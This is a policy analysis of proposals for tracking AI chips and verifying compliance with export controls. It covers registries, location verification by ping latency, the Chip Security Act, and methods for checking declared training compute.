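A factory such as TSMC's makes dozens of AI processors on each wafer of silicon. During testing, it burns an identity number into each processor by blowing microscopic fuses. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this number usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the processor's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the number by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

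The processor then goes to a packaging plant, which joins it to its high-bandwidth memory. Some processors fail their tests before this stage, so the registry could start recording AI chips at packaging, when they are complete.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes that manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a chip. If a chip were diverted, the last holder on record would be responsible, which would give sellers more reason to check their customers. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

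Spot checks test whether the registry's entries are true. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper method, which no government yet uses to enforce export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the controls, would pick serial numbers at random. It would give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had sold the chips to a buyer in China would struggle to get them back in time. Because the bureau would choose the chips, the owner also could not steer inspectors away from certain boxes, as Nvidia's staff suspected had happened at Megaspeed.

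### A few factories and many resellers

Registering chips when they are made is feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add TSMC's advanced packaging, which has no rival of comparable scale or yield, to the bottlenecks in logic chips, memory and lithography. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. Belfield suggests a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By comparison, each type of dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

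A verifier can also check these companies' records against each other. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report sending 800,000 stacks to a packaging plant. The plant should then have registered close to 100,000 chips, allowing for a few failures. If it registered only 80,000, the verifier would ask what happened to the other 160,000 stacks.

TSMC is based in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. The IAEA inspects them under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

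The sales network of server builders, distributors and resellers is much wider than the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to track every chip's paperwork through this network. They rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because companies can forge the documents or hide behind other companies. A registry's entries will therefore be most reliable at the factory and become less reliable as chips are resold.

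### A balance for one operator

Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 chips on the registry at the start of the year. During the year it buys 6,000, sells 2,000 and reports 1,000 as scrapped. The calculation is the same as for plutonium:

50,000 + 6,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = 53,000

At the end of the year inspectors find 52,400 chips, so 600 are missing, about 1.1% of the expected stock. Measurement error cannot explain the difference. Inspectors can compare the numbers they read from the chips with the registry to identify the 600 missing chips and ask about each one.

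There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps 300 chips are at a repair centre, 200 have gone to a buyer who has not reported the purchase, and staff threw out the last 100 without telling anyone. Inspectors can confirm the first two explanations by finding the chips, but may never be able to confirm the third. The company could also have sold the 600 to a smuggler or moved them to an undeclared building. Or someone may have diverted part of the delivery of 6,000 before it arrived, in which case the company could be a victim. If inspectors can tell from the numbers that all 600 belong to one delivery, diversion on the way is more likely, whereas unreported scrapping would probably affect the oldest machines.

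On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 600 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow, in about 20 days. At the 2025 price they give, those chips would cost nearly $19 million.

The totals can also match when chips are missing. If the company replaced 600 missing chips with unregistered ones, inspectors would still count 53,000, and only the identity numbers would reveal the switch. Reading every number would take a long time, but inspectors could make random return requests instead. About 260 requests would give a 95% chance of naming at least one of the missing 600.

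### What each design would record

A proposal in the magazine Asterisk, written in the months after ChatGPT's release, describes a simple registry that would list each chip's number and owner, record changes of ownership, and track damaged and retired chips. The author, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, compares it to existing registries of cars and shares and does not consider it technically difficult. A government agency would most likely run the registry, but an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it.

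A record of owners does not show who is using the chips. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes a registry, run by a non-profit, that would also record rentals, such as OpenAI's.

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) examines how the United States could set up a registry. Registering chips at manufacture would involve only two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and most other designers rent out computing time on their chips instead of selling them. Tracking chips abroad would be harder. American companies already have to report transfers of some military goods, but the United States has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. To require such reports, it would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made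 goods that depend on American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American supplies, including future AI chips.

Convergence Analysis, the research group that published Cheng's report, thought the president could order such a registry immediately, but warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security was severely underfunded. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the bureau's funding gap.

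The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow the Commerce Department to keep a narrower registry, covering only exported AI chips and recording the location and current user of each. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a later version of the proposal, keeps this power but imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States. Such a registry could help to catch smugglers abroad, but it would be a poor basis for an international agreement because it would leave out chips in the United States, which has most of the largest data centres.

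Krawec proposes hardware inventories for data centres that would cover ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling as well as AI chips. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips listed with the equipment that supports them. If a building had cooling and cabling for 5,000 chips but listed only 3,000, the owner would have to explain why. The inventories would also need serial numbers, or a company could truck the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors.

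Krawec calls a chip registry conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low because there is no central body to demand the inventories. Ansari rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. These ratings are compatible because Ansari assesses whether the technology is ready, while Krawec also considers who would be willing to adopt it and whether governments would have to cooperate.

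The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) would create such a body, under a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Each entry would give the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the central body would have to approve it. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house these clusters in declared buildings open to inspection.

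Under the treaty's definition, two servers with eight H100s each could go unregistered, but adding a third in the same building would require all 24 chips to be registered. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every loose chip, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. This spares small owners from registering, but it makes it easier for someone to collect loose chips unnoticed. The timetable is also inconsistent, because the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and register all the clusters it covers, while an appendix allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

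### Chips sold before the registry began

A registry that covers only new chips gives no reliable count of the chips that existed before it began. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation becomes outdated within months or years. This is a good argument if the aim is to control who can build the leading models. Scher and colleagues reply that, under a treaty banning training above a fixed amount of computation, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the world total becomes very small.

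Old chips can also keep working for years. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. If that rate held, about 98% of the chips in use today would still work in five years.

When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after years of enriching uranium outside safeguards, the IAEA used the enrichment plants' old operating records to check the country's first declaration of nuclear material. To establish a similar starting count for chips, Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their clusters, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server builders. Governments could also pay owners to hand in chips, including broken ones.

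TSMC's production records could provide a further check. The blogger nacicankaya infers, without confirmation from the company, that TSMC has kept the identity number of every AI chip it has made. Comparing these numbers with the declarations would show which chips were undeclared. This would be useful only if nobody had altered the records, and nacicankaya points out that a TSMC employee could delete entries to help smugglers.

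To prevent this, nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash of its records now. The company would hash each chip's entry, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. Any later change to an entry would change the final hash. If the records covered 20 million chips, TSMC could prove that an entry was in the original records by revealing it along with about 25 of the intermediate hashes. But inspectors could not use the hash to detect a chip that TSMC had left out from the start.

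Even perfect production records would not show where the undeclared chips were, or whether they still existed. If owners had 20 million chips and discarded 0.45% each year, they would throw away 90,000 annually, mostly without proof of destruction. Someone could easily hide the 20,000 chips in Parshall's example by recording them as discarded.

Smuggled chips are even harder to trace, because the official sales records may end with a front company. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The United States could not force the current owners to list them in an American registry. Under the draft treaty, the Chinese government would have to find the chips, and the United States would have to judge whether China had really tried.

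### Factories outside the registry

A registry built around TSMC and Nvidia would also miss chips made in Chinese factories. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter chip controls, quotes a former US official who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap will widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, and its Horinger campus has about four times the computing capacity in Parshall's example.

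Inspectors could cover China's factories only if China joined the registry. The draft treaty would then halt AI chip production at any plant inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible if the computation needed for a violation falls far enough. They think such factories would still be easier to find than the data centres using the chips.

### False scrapping and copied identities

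The cloud company in the example could have hidden its 600 missing chips by reporting them as scrapped. If it had reported 1,600 chips scrapped instead of 1,000, the expected total would have been 52,400, the number the inspectors found.

Failure rates offer a rough check on such reports. At 0.45% a year, a company with 50,000 chips would replace about 225, so even 1,000 replacements looks high. But companies also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. The rate is also uncertain, since it is based on only about five replacements a year at one centre.

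The draft treaty therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until the central body has certified its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight, or sell parts from them without permission. Inspectors would also need to read each chip's identity number before it was shredded, because an owner could otherwise substitute a cheaper chip and keep the real one.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use the same trick with return requests by moving a chip's label to another chip or sending in a replica. The number stored in fuses inside the processor is harder to change. Someone with electrical access could corrupt it by blowing more fuses, but could not reconnect blown ones to produce any number they wanted. That would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, which nacicankaya says laboratories can detect.

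The number is not secret, so a smuggler can still copy it. In principle, the smuggler could wire a small device to the test pins of a dummy board and have it transmit a real chip's number. An inspector can rule this out by using the secret key inside the chip, but must switch the chip on to do so.

### Objections from companies and governments

Companies may worry about trade secrets, because a full registry would show who had bought how many chips and where they had put them. Since the identity number includes a processor's position on the wafer, a competitor with enough of these numbers could estimate how many of TSMC's processors fail. Krawec proposes keeping hardware inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. TSMC's published hash would not reveal individual entries, and the company could add chips in batches of undisclosed size to conceal how many it had made.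 But confidentiality rules would not protect the companies if someone hacked the registry.

Governments have a similar concern about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the act's security mechanisms to locate chips in sensitive government and military systems. On the related issue of privacy, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that location checks would not reveal what a chip is computing and would collect far less information than companies such as Nvidia already gather about their customers.

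That is a reasonable answer on privacy, but it does not address the risk of attack. A single list of every large cluster would be more useful to a hacker or an air force than records scattered among many companies. The draft treaty's commentary cites the 1991 START I treaty, under which the superpowers exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Classifying the list keeps it from outsiders but does not answer Iran's complaint about other members of the IAEA.

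A government could also misuse a registry against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse their treaty, which centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers as well as chips. They reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. This will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence. Their proposed safeguards are relevant to other readers too. They would limit the authorities' powers, make their work transparent and place them under multilateral control, but the details are not worked out. The threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also exempt almost all individuals.

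The most difficult political objection is that a registry could make other countries more dependent on the United States. Convergence Analysis expected American allies to resist mandatory reporting of foreign sales as an overreach of US power and surveillance. Belfield's proposal goes further and would require countries to accept international safeguards before importing the most advanced chips. Belfield concedes that this would resemble the NPT's division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it, and China could see it as hostile.

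Belfield replies that US export controls already restrict these countries, and that an agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. The argument is stronger for China, which the controls target directly, than for a country that can already buy the chips. Belfield also accepts that restrictions encourage smuggling, but wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered it relatively small and insignificant. Epoch AI's later estimate contradicts that view.

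Ansari argues that many countries would refuse to let one party have the power to disable chips remotely. A registry can work without that power, and the House amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. Even so, the United States could use what it learned from an American-run registry to decide who may buy the next generation of chips. The draft treaty would divide control by giving both the United States and China a veto over the central body's decisions, which would leave other countries dependent on permission from both.

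## Chips that report their location

A registry lists where each chip should be, but someone still has to check. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Inspectors can visit only a few of the chips. A chip that is switched on and connected to the internet can be checked more cheaply. It can sign a message with a secret key, and the time the reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be.

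### A signature only one chip can make

Hardware attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a pair of matching numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which has no command for reading it out. The manufacturer records the public key so that a verifier can look it up. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses the H100's keys into the chip when it is made.

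To check a chip, a verifier sends it a previously unused random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature. The verifier then looks up the chip's public key in the manufacturer's records and uses it to check whether the signature matches the number.

For example, suppose a chip's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and its private key is 7. The verifier sends the challenge 4. The chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the challenge, so the signature is genuine. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real chips use a different formula and far longer numbers, which make that impractical.

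The challenge has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record a chip's replies before shipping it to China and play them back later. The chip can also sign a summary of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, so that the verifier can tell whether someone has altered the firmware.

A correct signature shows that the chip with that key replied, but not where the chip was at the time. A replica server with copied labels could not have produced the signature.

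### From delay to distance

Ping-based location verification adds a clock. The verifier sends the challenge from a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location, and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute the signature. These delays enlarge the estimated area but cannot put the chip outside it.

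Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Singapore, but a smuggler has taken them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore that sent the chips a message would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply, even through a perfectly straight fibre-optic cable. The smuggler can delay the reply, which makes a chip look further away than it is, but cannot make it arrive sooner. A radio link would be faster than fibre, because signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, but the round trip would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

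*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that locating a chip by how quickly it answers a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. How much precision is needed depends on the place. Singapore is far enough from China that an error of 500 km does not matter, but Hanoi is only about 330 km from Nanning, in southern China. A chip in Nanning could in principle answer a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds, so the verifier would need a reply in less than 3.3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning.

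Busy networks also slow replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. The verifier can send several challenges and keep the fastest result. If traffic delays one reply in five, and the delays are independent, ten replies will all be slow about once in ten million attempts. Repetition doesn't help when an internet provider routes all of a site's traffic through a distant city. The verifier then needs a landmark with a better connection to the site. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates both the software version and chip registries as near-term.

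In a news story carried by LexisNexis, an Nvidia official said the company's own location feature would come first to its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than earlier generations. Nvidia was still examining options for the older chips, including the H100 and H200.

### Which checks are good enough

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and methods that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The report assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability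 or accuracy.

Inventory tools would be insecure because they typically run on the owner's computers and report what the owner's system contains. A company that had sold 600 chips to a smuggler could leave the old entries in place, and the tool would still list them. To detect this, the tool would need a signed reply from each chip and a clock that the owner did not control, which would make it a ping system.

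CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what inspections and remote checks, or pings, would cost and how many diverted chips each method should detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible for chips in use, since a server can challenge a million chips for little more than it costs to challenge a thousand, while an inspector has to travel to every site. But no government has run a ping system against real smugglers, so the researchers had to assume how well pings would work.

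The running costs are also uncertain. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests more than Brass and Aarne's figure of $1 million. Part of the difference may be the cost of following up on alarms, which involves contacting the owner and sometimes sending an inspector.

CSET supports a ping system with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own method at first while regulators gather evidence on what works. A single body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, however many times it changed hands. That body would in effect need a registry, because a location is suspicious only if it differs from the declared one. CSET also wants an independent operator to run the servers, because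 a chip company would have a conflict of interest in checking on its own customers.

### Combining pings with visits

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as the first check, and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Suppose an exporter has sold chips to 200 data centres, and pings raise alarms at twelve of them. Video calls might show that nine of the alarms came from faulty network connections, which would leave three sites to visit instead of 200.

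They warn that owners can stage a video inspection or feed it AI-generated images. A video call is therefore more useful for diagnosing a fault at a site inspectors have reason to trust than for clearing a site they suspect.

Avellar and Grunewald are more willing than CSET to use imperfect checks. They include video inspections as well as the random requests to send chips to a US embassy. They think a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises the cost of smuggling. This is reasonable for a second or third check, but a system that relied mainly on video would be easy to fool.

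The Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to act on the results, is underfunded, and Avellar and Grunewald add that its technology is outdated. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bureau's limited resources have made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that need few additional government staff. Exporters or accredited auditors could carry out some of the checks, although no accreditation system exists yet.

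*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, examines whether technical controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Pings alone cannot, because the bureau's staff still have to investigate the leads they provide, establish who moved the chips and bring a case. Feldgoise also expects pings to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says nobody can know how much.

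### Chips that do not reply

A chip cannot reply to a ping while it is switched off, packed in a crate or disconnected from the internet. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings give little information during shipping and storage. Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was in this position.

A regulator can treat a missing reply as a warning if the rules set a deadline for each chip to reply. In the Super Micro case, many of the servers had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025. If the rules had required every chip to reply from its declared location within three months of delivery, missing replies would have alerted the regulator by mid-August at the latest. The defendants allegedly set up replicas for the auditors that month, and the replicas could not have replied either. The buyer might have asked for more time by claiming that its data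 centre was not ready. The allegedly false leases would have supported that claim, so an inspector would still have needed to visit the building.

The new owner of a smuggled chip can keep it offline permanently, because chips in a data centre can train a model without the public internet once the data is on site. Pings can therefore show that a chip is missing but not where it has gone. If the owner does connect the chip, a server may get a reply too slow for the declared location, and landmarks near China could narrow down where the chip is.

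Some honest owners also keep chips offline. Armed forces and intelligence agencies, for example, isolate some of their computers for security. If a regulator assumed that every chip that didn't report its location was smuggled, it would wrongly accuse these owners, so it needs another way to check on them, such as a visit.

### Violators who tamper with the chip

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat its attestation. Ansari argues that how much this matters depends on the violator, and distinguishes three tiers:

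- Commercial companies trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. Ansari thinks that existing protections can, in principle, deal with them.
- Well-funded groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them. They could realistically attack some chips, but not on an industrial scale.
- National governments with specialised laboratories. They could overcome the protection on individual chips, though doing so for thousands would be too expensive even for them. Ansari is more concerned that a government could compromise the supply chain, which would affect a whole production run.

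Ansari does not expect anyone to build a chip that resists every attack. The aim is to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and to ensure that an attack by a government leaves evidence for inspectors, as breaking an IAEA seal does. Current chips are not built to that standard. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect cloud customers who share hardware, and a RAND report that Ansari quotes says these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

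In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a national system would have to distinguish millions of chips. If one in every 10,000 chips could be mistaken for any given chip, each chip in a population of a million would have about 100 others that could pass for it.

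Smugglers are unlikely to choose tampering first while they can disconnect a chip without attracting attention. Tampering would become more attractive if a missing reply led to an inspection, so stricter rules about missing replies would also call for stronger keys.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Later versions allow more time and more choice. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 House amendment would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination.

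Under the amendment, the mechanism could be pings to a trusted server, regular on-site audits, or regular signed statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could vary the requirements by region and company. Only American companies, their subsidiaries and others that the department considers reliable could use signed statements, and American companies would also have to show that they kept secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal.

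Signed statements would suit a company such as Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad and would have a lot to lose if it lied. But they are attestations on paper, and they fail if the person signing is part of the scheme. Super Micro is an American company too, and prosecutors accuse one of its founders. (It would probably not have qualified, because it sold the servers instead of operating them.)

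If the amendment's deadlines became law at the end of 2026, they would fall as follows:

| Time allowed | What the Commerce Department would do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips | End of 2027 |
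| 2 years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, then repeat this annually for three years | End of 2028 |
| 2 more years | Require stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate | End of 2030, after the first assessment |

The final rule could require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair the fault. Regulators could then act on missing replies, but the amendment lets the department decide whether to include this requirement and how long to allow for repairs.

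The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes or a "geofence" that stops a chip working outside an approved area. A ping system would therefore have to use software or firmware on unmodified chips. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such requirements. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

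The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would not need a mechanism unless their owners moved them. The requirement would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.

Congress is close to passing some version of the Chip Security Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version included the act and two other export-control measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported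 that businesses would face new requirements to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The details may differ from those in the June amendment.

Lawmakers had worked on the measures for months, but Huang's Senate testimony about smuggling persuaded more of them to act. In 2025 Nvidia led lobbying, with White House support, to remove another chip-export measure from that year's defence bill.

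### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He recalled its representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

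Foster wants the act to pass, so this account is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's work on its own location feature also suggests that the company considers the technology feasible. The association's objection that the requirements are untested is stronger, because a feature that helps willing customers keep track of their chips has not been tried against an owner who is trying to hide them.

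Other critics think the act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. The June amendment has the same wording. The Commerce Department could still add such a requirement in its regulations, and the Super Micro case gives it a good reason to do so. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, but acknowledges that they are maximums. CSET's proposal for a testing period is an argument for using at least some of that time.

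The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could use a security mechanism to locate, disrupt or disable chips. American and allied customers buy the same chips, so a flaw could affect their systems too. The center also points out that the Senate bill told officials to study ways of modifying how chips function after export. The CAIS Action Fund replies that ping software creates no backdoor or kill switch and serves only to confirm a chip's approximate region. The June amendment partly addresses the objection, because it does not direct the department to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But any additional software can contain mistakes, so the risk depends on how well the companies write and test it.

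Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to a server chosen by the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, a less powerful model made for the Chinese market, contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. CSET recommends an independent operator, which might reassure some buyers, though the Bureau of Industry and Security would still certify it.

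Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The first claim looks too strong for a system that only has to confirm a chip's region occasionally, but the second is correct.

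Export controls have so far been mainly about where chips are, and US rules generally let Chinese companies rent them in other countries. That may soon change. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. A company in Shenzhen could then break the rules by using a chip in Singapore without a licence, and location checks would not detect this because the chip would not have moved.

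## Checking what chips computed

A chip that responds to a ping from Singapore could be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Many proposed rules on AI depend on which of these it is doing, and for how long. Inspectors cannot tell by looking at the chip, so they have to test the owner's account of what it did.

### Self-reporting under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training has two weeks to tell the European Commission. The developer works out the figure itself. Commission guidelines from 2025 let it multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. It can also multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per weight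 for each token. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a run that used slightly more than 10²⁵.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model, ask for access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can use the documents to compare the hardware count with the model count. But the Act gives it no specific power to enter a data centre and measure what the chips are doing, so the figures behind both counts come from the developer. Ansari adds that regulators have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

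### A compute budget

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they can perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run that used this whole data centre for a month would therefore just cross the EU threshold. If the developer says it trained a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens, the six-operations rule gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the data centre estimate.

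A verifier can extend this calculation to everything the data centre does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which the owner logs every job and the verifier compares the total with what the chips could have done. Ten thousand chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the owner declares 4 million hours of training, 2.6 million of inference, and 300,000 of repairs and idle time. That leaves 300,000 hours, about 4%, unexplained. At 40% of full speed, those hours would allow 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, which is less than the 10²⁴ that the draft superintelligence treaty would permit. If the same gap appeared every month, the total would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within three months, just as small monthly losses of plutonium can add up to enough for a bomb.

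An owner can account for all the hours its chips ran and still misreport the operations they performed. Training software often repeats some calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An owner who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations would have 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP left for other work. To rule this out, a verifier has to know how efficiently each job could have run on those machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating this among the unsolved research problems.

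### Shavit's training record

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs really happened. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check this for training, and later proposals build on it. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It works as follows:

1. Before training starts, the developer logs a hash of its settings and of the training data in the order it will use them. It cannot change either later without changing the hash.
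2. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses a chip, copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in false weights just beforehand.
3. The developer saves the whole model at intervals. These checkpoints, the data and the settings together form a training transcript.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
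5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, and repeats the training on the recorded data to see whether it arrives at the later one.

The re-run passes if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

where W is the set of weights in the developer's later checkpoint, W′ is the set the verifier obtained, and ε is a small allowance for numerical noise. The weights of a large model depend on everything that happened during training, so Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same numbers.

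The verifier can check a transcript by repeating only a random sample of its segments. As with fake servers, a sample of 45 would almost certainly expose a transcript in which a tenth of the segments are false. In a run of 1,000 segments, repeating 45 takes 4.5% of the original computation. If only one segment is false, the sample has only a 4.5% chance of including it.

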